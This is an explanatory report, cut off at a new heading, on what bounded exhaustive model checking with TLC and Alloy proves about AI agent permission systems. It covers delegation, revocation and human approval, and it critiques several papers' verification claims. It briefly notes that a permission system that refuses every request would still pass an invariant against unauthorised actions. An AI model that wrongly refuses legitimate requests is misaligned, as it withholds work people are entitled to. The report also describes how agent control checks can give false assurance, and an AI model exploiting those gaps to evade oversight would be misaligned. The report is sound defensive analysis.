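# How much assurance bounded exhaustive checking gives for AI agent permission systems

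## Background: agent permissions and bounded exhaustive checking

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as opening files, querying a database, sending messages, or handing part of its task to another agent. A permission system is the rules and software that decide which actions an agent may take, and on whose behalf. Faults in these rules are hard to find by reading or ordinary testing, because many appear only when several events happen in a particular order. Designers therefore write a simplified but precise description of the rules, called a model, and run a program that examines every behaviour of the model up to a fixed number of agents, permissions and steps. This is a bounded exhaustive check, and the fixed numbers are its bounds. A result such as "several million states, no violation" sounds strong because the check covers every case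 within the bounds, but it is less clear how much assurance it gives about a system much larger than the model.

### An example with three agents

Suppose a user wants a summary of some project files sent to a client. The user authorises a planning agent to read files and send mail. The planner passes the permission to read files to one worker agent and the permission to send mail to another. A person must approve each message before the mail worker sends it, and the user can revoke all these permissions at any time.

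Workflows like this are common in the literature. In their survey of the field, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) use the example of an assistant that collects approved records, drafts a report, delegates the review and delivers the result to an outside recipient. The literature also gives a reason to treat mail more strictly than files. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) class sending an external email as irreversible and drafting one as reversible, and argue that irreversible tasks need tighter controls.

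A grant g permits an agent to take a set of actions, called the grant's authority and written A(g). The grants from the user to the planner and from the planner to the mail worker form a delegation chain. Under the narrowing rule, a delegated grant may never permit more than the grant it came from, so if the planner creates a grant h from g, A(h) must be a subset of A(g). The planner in the example holds {read file, send mail}, so it may pass on {send mail}. It could not do so if the user had given it only {read file}. Because every link obeys this rule, the last agent in a chain of any length can take only actions that the user originally allowed.

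Revocation withdraws a grant, usually together with every grant derived from it. If the user revokes the planner's grant, both workers should lose theirs. Designs differ on what happens when an agent has a second source of authority. VERA, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang describe, preserves access to a shared agent as long as one independent path of grants remains valid. The modeler has to decide how revocation works in such cases before anyone can check the model.

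Zhou and Zhang define an approval as explicit confirmation, by a user or a designated reviewer, of a sensitive operation or an expanded grant. Before the mail worker sends a message, it needs both a live grant and an approval for that particular message. It can have one without the other, and the conditions under which someone approved a message can change while the message is queued.

### States, properties and counterexamples

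A state is a complete snapshot of the model at one moment, including which grants exist, which requests are waiting, and which messages have been sent. A step turns one state into another, as when the reviewer approves a request. A state is reachable if some sequence of permitted steps leads to it from a starting state.

An invariant is a condition that must hold in every reachable state, so a single bad state violates it. In the example, "the log contains no message that went out under a withdrawn grant" is an invariant. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, for instance that a revoked agent eventually stops. However long the agent has been running, it might still stop at the next step, so the checker has to find a run in which it never stops. In a finite model, such a run ends up repeating a loop of states forever.

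A counterexample is a sequence of steps that leads the model to violate a required property. It is a checker's most useful output because a designer can replay it to see where the rules fail.

### Exploring every state, breadth first

The mail half of the example is small enough to explore by hand. Leave out the file worker, allow a single message, and start from the state in which the planner holds the user's grant. Five steps are possible:

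- Delegate: the planner, while it holds the user's grant, grants "send mail" to the mail worker.
- Request: the mail worker, while its grant is live, asks for approval of its message.
- Approve: the reviewer approves a waiting request.
- Send: the mail worker sends an approved message.
- Revoke: the user withdraws the planner's grant for good, and the mail worker's grant disappears with it.

A breadth-first search finds every state one step from the start, then every state two steps away, and so on, skipping any state it has already found.

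| Steps from the start | New states |
|---|---|
| 0 | Planner authorised, nothing delegated |
| 1 | Mail worker's grant live, no request; everything revoked, no request |
| 2 | Grant live, request waiting |
| 3 | Grant live, request approved; grant revoked, request waiting |
| 4 | Grant live, message sent; grant revoked, request approved |
| 5 | Message sent and grant revoked afterwards; message sent after revocation |

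The last state in the table violates the invariant. The step "send" checks only the approval, so the worker can still send after the user has revoked its grant. One counterexample is delegate, request, approve, revoke, send. In another, the reviewer approves after the revocation. Both reach the same state at the fourth step, and the search stores that state once. If the designer also requires the grant to be live when the worker sends, the search covers all nine reachable states and finds no violation. A search limited to four steps would have found no violation in the faulty version either.

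TLC, the standard checker for the specification language TLA+, works this way. *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) describes its two data structures, a set of all states known to be reachable and a queue of states whose successors are still to be examined. TLC takes a state from the front of the queue and computes every possible next state. If a next state is new, TLC tests it against the invariant. If the state passes, TLC records it with a pointer to the state it came from and, unless it exceeds a user-set limit, adds it to the back of the queue. If it fails, TLC follows the pointers back to the start to produce the counterexample. Because TLC examines nearer states first, the counterexample is as short as possible, at least when TLC runs as a single thread. The developers' current guide, TLA+'s *Codebase Architecture Walkthrough*, describes the same queue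 and set.

TLC's search may not be fully exhaustive, because it saves space by storing a 64-bit fingerprint of each known state instead of the state itself. Two different states could share a fingerprint, and TLC would then skip one of them. If fingerprints behave like random numbers, the chance of any such collision among 12 million states is about four in a million, so this is rarely the main concern.

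The first version of TLC could check only invariants. *Specifying and Verifying Systems With TLA+* (Lamport, Matthews and colleagues) describes a later version that also checks liveness properties. This takes more time and memory because TLC has to store and search the graph of steps between states as well as the states themselves.

### How Alloy differs from TLC

With Alloy, the other tool that recurs in this field, the user describes a structure by declaring types of object (agents, permissions, grants) and writing constraints on how they relate, then states a property to check. Jackson (2019), in *Alloy*, describes the method as running all small tests. A limit of five, for example, covers every case with at most five objects of each type. Alloy's users call this limit the "scope", which can be confusing because papers on agents often use the same word for authority.

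Alloy turns each possible relationship into a yes-or-no variable, so "the planner has granted send mail to the mail worker" becomes one bit. It then uses a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values making a logical formula true, to search for an assignment that obeys all the constraints and breaks the property. Any such assignment is a counterexample. If the solver proves that there is none, the property holds for every structure within the bounds. The solver can rule out huge groups of structures with a single deduction instead of checking them one at a time, and in practice it usually examines only a tiny part of the space.

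The difference matters for delegation. A plausible rule is that an agent may grant a permission only if someone has granted it that permission. Alloy will quickly produce a structure that obeys this rule even though the planner and the mail worker have authorised each other and the user has authorised nobody. TLC reports this pattern only if some run leads to it. That could happen if the user authorises the planner, the two agents authorise each other, and the user then revokes the original grant. The agents' grants would survive if the system removes a grant only when its grantor no longer holds the permission from anyone. If the designer forgot to model revocation, Alloy would still report the pattern but TLC would not.

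The tools also treat the sizes they are given differently. *Alloy meets TLA+* (Macedo and Cunha, 2016) compares them on a model of hotel locks that have no connection to the front desk. A lock rejects the previous guest's key only after the next guest has used a newer one, so revocation is delayed and a guest who has checked out can still get in. This fault needs one room with three keys: the original and one for each of two successive guests. With a limit of three, Alloy considers any number of rooms up to three, including one room that has all three keys. It uses exactly three keys, because the model puts the keys in order and Alloy fixes the number of ordered objects at the limit. TLC uses the exact values given for its constants. With three rooms, three keys and at least one key per room, no room has a spare key to issue, so the fault cannot occur. Macedo and Cunha remark that a distracted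 user could miss it this way. Letting the number of rooms in use vary solves the problem, and in an agent model it is often enough to allow idle agents.

TLC is better suited than Alloy to checking behavior over time. Given a finite model, it follows runs of any length until no new states appear. Alloy traditionally limited the number of steps too, and in the hotel model it misses the fault if the limit is below five instants. Alloy 6 can pass the problem to separate model checkers that cover runs of every length, because the limits on objects make the state space finite. Unless the user asks for this, the default is ten steps, according to an answer in the Alloy forum thread *Larger scope to make sure?*. As a rough guide, Alloy suits questions about how grants connect, and TLC suits questions about the order of events.

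### Why checks need bounds

Neither tool can simply be run with as many agents as a real deployment has. The running example has three agents and two permissions. Any agent could grant either permission to either of the other two, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible direct grants. Each grant is present or absent, which gives 2^12 = 4,096 patterns of grants. A laptop can check all of these almost instantly. With ten agents and five permissions, there are 10 × 9 × 5 = 450 possible grants and 2^450 patterns, roughly 3 × 10^135. A machine that had checked a billion patterns a second since the beginning of the universe would have covered fewer than 10^27 of them.

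These figures overstate the work because narrowing rules out many patterns, and a checker need not distinguish patterns that differ only in the names of the agents and permissions. But renaming reduces the number of patterns by a factor of at most 10! × 5!, about 435 million. Applied to the full count, that would still leave more than 10^126 patterns. The figures also understate the work because a state includes pending requests, approvals and messages in transit, each of which multiplies the total. This growth is known as state explosion.

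In practice, exhaustive checking becomes infeasible even at small sizes. Lamport and colleagues report a check of the protocol that keeps memory consistent in a multiprocessor computer. The largest instances they could feasibly run had three processors, one cache line and two data values, which gave about 12 million reachable states. At first, each run took several days. In the hotel comparison, raising the size from three to four increased the number of starting states alone from 776 to 18,960. At size four, TLC took 415 seconds to find a fault that Alloy found in under a second. Solvers can handle larger sizes, but they also have limits. A single relation among five objects has 2^25 possible values, as Jackson points out, and a small design with five such relations has about 10^37 states.

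### What a clean result proves

Suppose TLC finishes its search of the corrected mail model, extended to three agents and two permissions, and reports no violation. The result means that the invariant holds in every state the model can reach with exactly three agents and two permissions. If the user also limited the number of steps or the length of a message queue, the result covers only the states reachable within those limits. *A Survey of Automated Techniques for Formal Software Verification* (D'Silva, Kroening and Weissenbacher, 2008) states the consequence for step limits: "Bugs that require longer paths are missed." An Alloy result has the same form, except that for most types of object it covers models with at most the given number of objects, rather than exactly that number.

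Within its bounds, an exhaustive check is as good as a mathematical proof and much better than testing, but checking three agents doesn't show what happens with a fourth. This limit mattered in an earlier project at the same group. While working by hand on a proof for a related memory protocol, Lamport and colleagues found a fault whose simplest scenario needed four processors, two memory locations and more than 15 messages. An exhaustive check with three processors would have missed it. They believed that only a proof could have found it, because an instance large enough to show the fault had too many states to check exhaustively.

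A designer who wants to draw conclusions about every number of agents therefore needs a further argument. This can be an empirical argument based on the small scope hypothesis, which holds that most design faults show up in some small instance. It can also be a theorem that establishes a cutoff, a number of participants beyond which no new faults can appear.

Real systems can use far more agents than the three-agent model. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its agents had searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for unknown enzymes. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that the search ran for 21.5 hours without human input, across 949 agent sessions. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. The sessions may not all have run at once,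 so 949 is an upper bound on how many agents could have held permissions at the same time. Even a tenth of that number is about thirty times as many agents as in the model.

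## Reading a reported result: what was bounded, whether the search finished, whether the property could fail

Before anyone can judge what a small check implies for hundreds of agents, they need to know what the check covered. A phrase such as "three million states, zero violations" fits a thorough search, a search that gave up early, and a search for a fault that the model could never contain. Five questions help to tell these apart:

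1. Which quantities did the designer bound, and at what values?
2. Did the search empty its queue, or did it stop for some other reason?
3. Could the property fail at all?
4. Does a deliberately broken version of the model produce a counterexample?
5. Do the bounds leave room for the dangerous situation to arise?

The checker's settings and log usually show what was bounded and whether the search finished. Other questions, such as whether the property could fail, require reading the model itself. A counterexample needs much less scrutiny than a passing result, because a violation is a fault in the model however small the bounds are. In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use TLC to find counterexamples to replay against real software.

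### The Agent Control Protocol and its bounds

*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) is a good worked example because it gives the settings and outcome of each run. The protocol puts a checkpoint between an agent and the systems it acts on. The checkpoint gives each request a risk score, approves it if the score is below 40, denies it if the score is 70 or more, and otherwise escalates it. Reading scores 0, a financial action scores 35, and a restricted resource adds 45. The checkpoint also uses the agent's history. Once an agent has made a certain number of requests, called the flood threshold, the checkpoint denies whatever the agent asks for next. An agent that collects enough denials also enters a cooldown, during which the checkpoint approves none of its requests. A ledger records every decision.

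A real ledger can keep growing, but the model's ledger has a maximum length, and its clock stops at a maximum time. Fernandez ran the main version of the model four times:

| Agents | Ledger bound | Clock bound | Flood threshold | Distinct states | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 3,147,864 | Finished, no violations |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1,650,024 | Finished, no invariant violated, liveness not checked |
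| 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 27,648,560 | Finished, no invariant violated, but a liveness violation |
| 2 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 4,294,930,695 | Stopped when the disk filled, no invariant violated up to then |

The one-agent run allowed three kinds of action and two kinds of resource, so the agent could make six kinds of request. Its result therefore covers one agent that makes at most seven requests of these kinds while the clock ticks at most seven times.

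Fernandez also reports that the search reached a depth of 15, which follows directly from the bounds. Seven requests and seven clock ticks make 14 steps, and the starting state brings the total to 15. The same calculation gives the reported depths of 11 and 14 for the two finished runs with two agents. Fernandez takes the depth of 15 as a sign that the model explores varied behaviour before enforcement begins, but a depth figure of this kind adds no information beyond the settings.

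### Whether the search finished

The log of the one-agent run ends with "0 states left on queue", so TLC examined every state within the bounds. The largest run filled the disk with 584 GB of saved data and stopped after 10.5 hours, before it had examined every state.

The published figures allow an estimate of how much of the search was left. If the two-agent runs used the same kinds of action and resource as the one-agent run, two agents have 12 possible requests between them. A ledger with up to n entries can then take 1 + 12 + 12² + … + 12ⁿ forms, and each can occur at any of eight clock readings. For a ledger bound of 6, this gives 26.1 million states. TLC found 27.6 million, and differences in the timing of cooldowns can account for the rest, so the estimate looks sound. For a bound of 11, the formula gives about 6.5 trillion states. The run that filled the disk had found 4.3 billion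 of them, or roughly one in 1,500.

TLC searches breadth first, so the unfinished run covered the states nearest the start. There are 12⁹ (about 5.2 billion) states with nine ledger entries and an unmoved clock, more than the run found in total, so it cannot have covered every state nine steps from the start. Its fifteen threads made the order only approximately breadth first, but it probably did not reach ledgers with ten or eleven entries. Compared with the finished run at bound 6, it mostly added sequences with seven to nine requests and at most two clock ticks.

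Fingerprint collisions are a smaller concern, but with 4.3 billion states the chance of at least one is about 40%, so TLC may have skipped a state even in the region it covered.

Fernandez nevertheless writes in the abstract that two-agent safety "is verified at the correct ledger bound", and cites the 4.3 billion states. In the appendix, Fernandez goes further and describes the invariants as holding "regardless of scheduling or agent count". An unfinished search with two agents supports neither statement. Elsewhere in the appendix, Fernandez more carefully describes the work as model checking under a bounded model and disclaims any proof for unbounded executions or arbitrary parameter values, but the abstract omits these limits.

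Fernandez has another reason to expect the result to extend to more agents. Each agent has its own request counter and cooldown, so one agent's requests should not affect how the checkpoint treats another. This may well be right, but a proof of it would cover any number of agents, and checking billions of states would then add little.

### Properties that cannot fail

A central property of the protocol is risk determinism, which requires two requests for the same kind of action on the same resource to receive the same score. This lets an outside auditor recompute any score. In the basic version of the model, which predates the runs in the table, a function calculates the score from the action and the resource alone. The same inputs therefore always give the same score, and no sequence of steps can break the property. Fernandez acknowledges that it "holds by construction".

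A check like this is vacuous, and covering more states does not help. The basic model has two agents, four kinds of action and three resources, so each ledger entry can take 24 forms, and there are 8,308,825 possible ledgers with up to five entries. TLC can compare the entries in all of them, but it has no chance of finding a violation, as reading the definition of the scoring function would have shown.

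The basic model's main safety property has the same weakness. It requires every approved request to have a score of 39 or less, and the decision rule approves a request only if its score is below 40. If a mistake in the model set every score to zero, the checkpoint would approve everything, including administrative actions on restricted resources, and TLC would still report that both properties hold.

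In the main version of the model, the score also depends on the agent's earlier requests. It is still a function of its inputs, so determinism could fail only if the ledger recorded a different request count from the one the checkpoint used. Fernandez nonetheless considers determinism a substantial property in this version.

An invariant's name can also suggest more than the invariant checks. DelegationIntegrity requires only that no agent in a delegation chain delegates directly to itself. It does not check narrowing, although its name suggests that it does. The model contains one fixed chain of two links, and no step can change it, so checking the starting state is enough to determine whether the invariant holds. Checking the other three million states repeats the same test.

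Checking some of the other properties is more informative. One requires that an agent enter cooldown only after enough denials. Whether this holds depends on how several counters change during a run, so a mistake in updating them could violate the property.

A property that holds by construction is often a strength of a design. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) describes a system in which a trusted service refuses to sign any grant that exceeds the grant it came from. The assurance comes mainly from this rule, and much less from the 2.7 million states that TLC searched.

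A property of the form "if A happens, then B" can also be vacuous because A never happens. In the mail example, no message can go out under a withdrawn grant if the modeler forgot to let grants be withdrawn. The designer can easily test for this by checking the claim "nobody ever withdraws a grant", which should fail. The counterexample shows that the model can reach the situation the real property is about.

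### Breaking the model on purpose

A broader test is to remove the rule that should guarantee the property and run the check again. In the mail example, removing the requirement for a live grant produces a five-step counterexample. If the check still passes, either the property does not depend on the rule or the model never reaches a state in which the rule matters. If a designer removed the Agent Control Protocol's rule that denies requests after the flood threshold, the invariant about flooding should fail, while risk determinism would still pass.

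Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, apply this test to a system that gives agents budgets. Suppose a coordinator has authority for two payments and gives workers A and B authority for one each. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request but never receives a reply, so the coordinator assumes A has failed, takes back its unspent authority and passes it to B, which makes another payment. Then A's original payment goes through, and the agents have made three payments with authority for two. Zhu and Wang's rules prevent this by keeping A's authority reserved until there is proof of what happened to its payment. When they put the early refund back into the model, the check detects the fault.

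Their report is careful in other ways. They give 16,592 distinct states with none left in the queue, show separately that the model can reach the behaviour of interest, and claim zero violations only for the finite configuration they declare. The search is far smaller than any of Fernandez's, but a reader can tell much more easily what it establishes.

*RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests its rules in a similar way. The tool tells an agent working at the command line when a program is waiting for an answer. One rule holds back the agent's keystrokes until the agent has seen the question, so that a command typed in advance cannot accidentally confirm the deletion of a database. TLC and a second checker gave the same verdict on every configuration, and both produced a shortest counterexample when a rule was missing. All seven properties held with the rules in place, and five failed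 without them. The other two also held without the rules, so this comparison does not show that they depend on them.

Yang and colleagues also confirmed that the agent can still reply to a running program, interrupt it, and issue a new command afterwards. Permission systems need a test like this because a system that mistakenly refuses every request never violates an invariant about unauthorised actions, so it would pass a check of that invariant alone.

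Deliberately breaking even a very small model can show that the property being checked could fail. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) explored about 2,400 states for three agents that share documents, and obtained a counterexample by removing the rule that marks old copies as invalid.

Ideally, each property should have its own broken version of the model. TLC normally stops at the first violation, so a run in which one property fails doesn't show whether the others can fail too. *AgentRFC* (2026), which tests protocols for agents, avoids this problem by running TLC separately for each of 11 invariants.

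### Bounds that hide the dangerous case

The liveness violation in the Agent Control Protocol's bound-6 run shows how a bound can distort a result. The property requires that an agent that keeps making requests eventually be denied. In that run, two agents share a ledger with room for six entries, and the flood threshold is four. If each makes three requests, the ledger fills before either reaches the threshold. The model then allows no more requests, so the enforcement rule never takes effect.

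This is Fernandez's diagnosis, but it is unconfirmed because TLC ran out of memory while constructing a counterexample. An uneven split would fit the wording of the property better, because the property applies to agents that have reached the threshold, and with three requests each, neither has. If one agent makes four low-risk requests and the other uses the last two places in the ledger, the first agent has reached the threshold, but the ledger has no room for the fifth request, which the checkpoint would have denied. In either case, the model's limited ledger causes the violation, and the protocol itself may be sound.

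Fernandez concludes that the ledger must grow with the number of agents, and chose a bound of 11 for two agents. This bound would still not guarantee liveness as the property is worded, because one agent could make four requests and the other seven, filling the ledger. The model assumes that the checkpoint eventually processes any request it can, but it cannot process any when the ledger is full. Reserving part of the ledger for each agent would avoid the problem, and Fernandez lists this as future work.

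Here the bound caused a false alarm, which at least prompted an investigation. False reassurance is more dangerous, and the same runs contain an example. Fernandez takes the finished two-agent runs as confirmation that the checkpoint treats each agent independently. A demanding test would have both agents at the flood threshold at once. With a threshold of four, that takes eight ledger entries, but the ledger has only six. The smaller run has a threshold of three, so it would need six entries, but its ledger has only five. Neither finished run therefore includes a state in which both agents have reached the threshold, so neither could reveal a fault that appears only then. The unfinished run could reach such states, but probably only with the clock at or near its starting value.

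A designer can have the checker report when a bound would be exceeded. In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write coordination protocols for 48 multi-agent tasks, checked each protocol with TLC, and had the language model repair any that failed. By default, each message queue could hold three messages. They made this limit an invariant, so TLC reports a violation whenever a queue would exceed it. If the model being checked had blocked the fourth message instead, the search could have finished without an error and without exploring what happens once a fourth message is queued.

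By default, TLC also reports a deadlock whenever it finds a state in which nothing more can happen, which can help the designer find blocked behaviour. Fernandez's command for the one-agent run turns this check off. This is reasonable because every run of the model must eventually exhaust the ledger and the clock, but the designer then has to look for blocked behaviour in some other way.

Simplifying a model so that a search can finish may also remove the dangerous behaviour the search is meant to find. In the TraceFix experiment, five of the 29 repair attempts followed a search that had run out of time. Those repairs allowed fewer queued messages or simplified how agents retry failed actions. All 48 searches then finished, but Xia and colleagues warn that coverage narrows when a simplification removes real behaviour. They also ran agents with the protocols from before and after repair. The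 repaired protocols did clearly better where the original fault was a deadlock. Where the original problem was a timeout, one task showed no difference and another showed only a moderate one.

### What a state count measures

Readers can learn little from the number of states alone. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a protocol in which agents attach a checkable record to each claim, so that an auditor can later verify the claim against its source. Kadaboina checked three small models, with 2,345, 4,601 and 31,617 distinct states, and all three searches finished with no states left in the queue. The total of 38,563 combines searches of different models, so it does not describe one larger system. The models have two claims and an audit trail of at most six entries, which is just enough for both claims to be issued, verified and disclosed, since each step adds one entry.

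A further run with three claims, two agents and two verifiers checked 166 million states without finding a violation before it ran out of computing resources. It covered more than 4,000 times as many states as the three small models together, but it establishes less. The small searches rule out any violation within their bounds, while the large run stopped before it could show whether three claims can cause one. Kadaboina reports the large run separately as partial and leaves a proof for arbitrary scale to future work.

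Other checks from 2026 vary just as widely. *Anumati* (2026), a related protocol by Kadaboina, governs how one agent accepts another's policies and renews its consent when they change. *AID-Guard* (2026) describes how to authorise delegated actions and recover when it is unclear whether an action took place. The table compares these with the checks already discussed.

| Work | Tool | Bounds | Distinct states | Finished? | Claim |
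|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadaboina, small models | TLC | 2 claims, 6 audit entries | 38,563 in total | Yes | No violations in three models |
| Kadaboina, larger run | TLC | 3 claims, 2 agents, 2 verifiers | Over 166 million | No | No violation before it stopped |
| *Anumati* | TLC | 3 policy versions, 4 adherence events, 2 capability versions | All within bounds | Yes | Nine properties hold, no proof for other values |
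| Zhu and Wang | TLC and a separate explorer | A declared finite configuration | 16,592 | Yes | No violations in that configuration |
| *AID-Guard* | Two executable models | Depths 6 and 8 | 199 and 312 | Yes | Exhaustive only for the stated models |
| Xia and colleagues | TLC | 3 to 7 agents, usually 3 messages per queue | 30 to 7.7 million per task | Yes, after repairs | No coordination faults within bounds |
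| Yang and colleagues | TLC and a separate explorer | The modelled steps for one command | All orderings of those steps | Yes | Seven properties hold |
| Patil | TLC | Largest of several configurations | 2,744,789 | Yes | Six invariants hold |

The number of states is a reasonable measure of how much work the checker did but a poor one of assurance, partly because modelling choices can change it without changing what the check covers. Adding a yes-or-no variable that no rule uses can double the count, and treating interchangeable agents as identical, as Kadaboina does, reduces it. The number of transitions between states also matters. The larger AID-Guard model has only 312 states but 7,192 transitions, an average of 23 from each state.

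Two state counts from the same paper may not be comparable. TLC reports both the states it generated, including repeats, and the distinct states among them. Fernandez describes the largest run as 756 times the scale of the one-agent run, but this divides the largest run's distinct states by the one-agent run's generated states. Using distinct states for both gives a factor of 1,364. Neither ratio measures how much more confidence the larger run deserves.

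Xia and colleagues provide the best evidence on this point because they recorded both where faults occurred and how many states each protocol had. Nine of their tasks involved only locks, which prevent two agents from using the same resource at once. The protocols for these tasks had up to 2.1 million states, and all nine passed on the first attempt. The language model had used the well-known method of acquiring locks in a fixed order, so the many possible orderings of events were harmless. The three tasks based on a software release pipeline had between 30 and 45,000 states in their final versions, but needed five repairs in total. Across all the tasks, faults arose where messages interacted with retries, conditional choices or multi-step exchanges. A protocol with a few thousand states can contain many of these interactions even when one with millions contains none.

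## Choosing how many agents and objects to include: evidence from planted and real faults

Many of the checks described above include only two or three agents. Designers justify this with the small scope hypothesis. Several research groups have tested the hypothesis by planting faults in programs and counting how many a small exhaustive check catches. Their results generally support small checks, but also show that a bound one object too small can miss most of the faults.

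### What the hypothesis claims

The hypothesis comes from Daniel Jackson, who designed Alloy. Momtahan's *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy* states it as "most bugs occur at small enough scopes to be checked", where "scopes" means bounds. This is a claim about individual faults, but people also use the hypothesis to support two stronger claims. The first, about whole designs, is that for many models, if anything violates a property then something small does. A participant in the forum thread *Larger scope to make sure?* credits Jackson with this insight. The second, about what a passing check proves, appears in advice discussed in the same thread: if three to five objects of each type produce no counterexample, one is "highly unlikely (but not impossible)" at any size.

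The chance that a design is correct once it passes a check depends on both the share of faults the check detects and how many faults the designer is likely to have made. Suppose a designer makes twenty mistakes, and nineteen of them show up in a model with three agents. The check detects 95% of the faults, and the design fails. The designer fixes all nineteen and runs the check again. The design now passes, but it is still wrong. A 95% detection rate therefore doesn't mean that a design that passes has a 95% chance of being correct. The experiments with planted faults measure only the detection rate.

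### Planted faults in data structures

Researchers usually plant faults by mutation. They take a program they believe is correct and make one small edit, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". The edited copy is called a mutant. They run the original and the mutant on every valid input up to some bound. If the two behave differently on any input, the check has caught the mutant.

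Marinov, Andoni and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, applied this method to ten Java data structures, including lists, search trees and heaps. They made between 205 and 297 mutants of each. At the largest bounds they report, which were five for some structures and seven for others, the check caught between 88.9% and 99.6% of the mutants. Four of the structures show how much the last increase in the bound achieved:

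| Data structure | Bound | Inputs | Mutants caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search tree | 6 | 8,772 | 99.3% |
| | 7 | 41,300 | 99.3% |
| Binomial heap | 6 | 159,642 | 95.9% |
| | 7 | 2,577,984 | 96.9% |
| Fibonacci heap | 4 | 34,650 | 81.5% |
| | 5 | 941,058 | 88.9% |
| Tree of service names | 4 | 27,734 | 91.2% |
| | 5 | 417,878 | 93.7% |

For the binomial heap, testing 2.4 million more inputs caught three more mutants. For the Fibonacci heap, raising the bound from four to five caught 22 more, so four was too small.

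The true detection rates are probably higher than these figures, because some edits do not change what a program does, so no input can reveal them. Marinov and colleagues inspected some of the surviving mutants of the two structures with the lowest rates. All those they inspected in the Fibonacci heap were harmless. The other structure was too complex for them to be sure, but no input up to a bound of eight detected its surviving mutants.

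One mutant shows why the number of objects can matter. Removing an item from a search tree sometimes requires a loop that walks down a branch, moving one node further on each pass. The mutant goes back to the same node on each pass. In trees of up to four nodes, the loop runs at most once, so the mutant behaves like the original. With five nodes, the loop has to run twice, and the mutant loops forever. Trees of up to four nodes already exercise every line of the removal code, so a tester who stopped once every line had run would have missed the fault.

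A permission system has loops like this wherever it follows grants from one agent to the next, for example to find everything derived from a revoked grant. A mistake in how the loop advances might appear only when it has to advance twice. The model therefore needs a delegation chain long enough for each such loop to repeat.

Marinov and colleagues also compared checking every small input with checking a random sample of larger ones. For each structure, they randomly sampled the inputs allowed by the larger bound, taking as many as there were in the complete set for the next smaller bound. The random sample caught fewer mutants than the complete smaller set for five structures, the same number for three, and more for two, the Fibonacci heap and the tree of service names. Raising the bound also produced the largest gains in detection for those two structures. This suggests that random testing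 at larger sizes is most useful when an exhaustive check must stop while its detection rate is still rising.

Experiments often use data structures like these. Sharma, Gligoric and colleagues (2011) explain in *Testing Container Classes* that these structures were important to test because they are in standard libraries, and that researchers then used them to compare testing techniques. Researchers did not choose them for any resemblance to access rules, so evidence from other kinds of program is needed too.

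### Planted faults in logical rules

Answer-set programs are closer to a permission model. They state rules that a solution must obey, and a solver finds the solutions, much as in Alloy. In *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs*, Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues (2012) took 20 benchmark problems from a solver competition and made up to 300 mutants of each, using edits such as deleting a rule, dropping or negating a condition, and swapping one variable for another. These are also plausible mistakes in a permission policy. They bounded the number of different names in the input, counting objects of all types together.

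At the largest bounds, the check caught between 67% and 100% of the mutants, and more than 90% for ten of the 20 problems. Oetsch and colleagues conclude that small bounds were enough to catch every mutant that behaved differently from the original. They attribute the undetected mutants to redundancy in the benchmarks, since deleting a rule changes nothing if another rule has the same effect. But in some cases they inspected only a random sample of the undetected mutants, and for several problems the detection rate was still rising at the largest bound they report. Their conclusion is plausible, but the detection rates alone do not establish it.

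The rates at smaller bounds are more useful to someone choosing a bound:

| Problem | Mutants caught at each bound |
|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 2 names: 22%; 3 names: 43%; 4 names: 95% |
| Knight's tour | 5 names: 0%; 6 names: 77%; 7 names: 78% |
| Labyrinth | 6 names: 6%; 7 names: 7%; 8 names: 94% |
| Sokoban | 4 names: 60%; 5 names: 60%; 6 names: 84%; 7 names: 84%; 8 names: 94% |

The detection rate often jumps as the bound increases, instead of rising smoothly. Graph colouring is a simple example. The program must colour each node of a graph so that no two linked nodes have the same colour. The input counts that Oetsch and colleagues report match one node and two colours at a bound of three names, and two nodes and two colours at four. With only one node, there are no two nodes to link, so the tests cannot reveal a mistake in the rule about linked nodes. Adding a second node more than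 doubles the detection rate. The increase depended on which type of object received the extra name, which the total number of names does not show.

An unchanged detection rate is weak evidence that the bound is high enough if the last increase allowed few new situations. In the Sokoban example, the rate stays at 60% when the bound goes from four to five, so a designer might reasonably stop there, but about a third of all the mutants are detected only at six or eight. The fifth name increased the number of possible inputs only from 256 to 384, whereas the sixth increased it to 36,864.

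As a rule of thumb, Oetsch and colleagues suggest starting from the number of names the program itself mentions plus the largest number of different variables in any one rule. Their benchmarks needed a bound greater than this total, but never by more than a few names. In graph colouring, the program mentions no names and the largest rules have three variables, so the bound should be at least four, which is where detection reached 95%.

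No general procedure can confirm that a chosen bound is large enough. Oetsch and colleagues prove this even for Horn programs, which consist of simple if-then rules without negation. Suppose an algorithm could decide whether passing every test up to a given bound guarantees that a program is correct. We could then compare any two Horn programs by using one as the standard of correctness for the other. The programs differ if the algorithm answers no, and if it answers yes, running the finite set of tests shows whether they differ. The algorithm would therefore decide whether any two Horn programs always give the same output, which is known to be impossible. Particular kinds of rules may still allow a guarantee, and Momtahan aims to prove a theorem that gives a sufficient bound for some Alloy formulas.

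All of these experiments compared each mutant with a correct program, which the designer of a new system doesn't have, and counted any difference in output as a detection. Later work on answer-set programs used more realistic ways of judging outputs. Small bounds still caught a high proportion of errors, but the results varied between benchmarks and were reliable only when the method of judging was good enough. A model check detects only violations of the stated properties, so a fault that lets an agent widen its own authority can appear in a model with two agents and still go unnoticed if no invariant forbids it. The published detection rates are therefore optimistic for a model with only a handful of invariants.

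### When larger bounds appear to do worse

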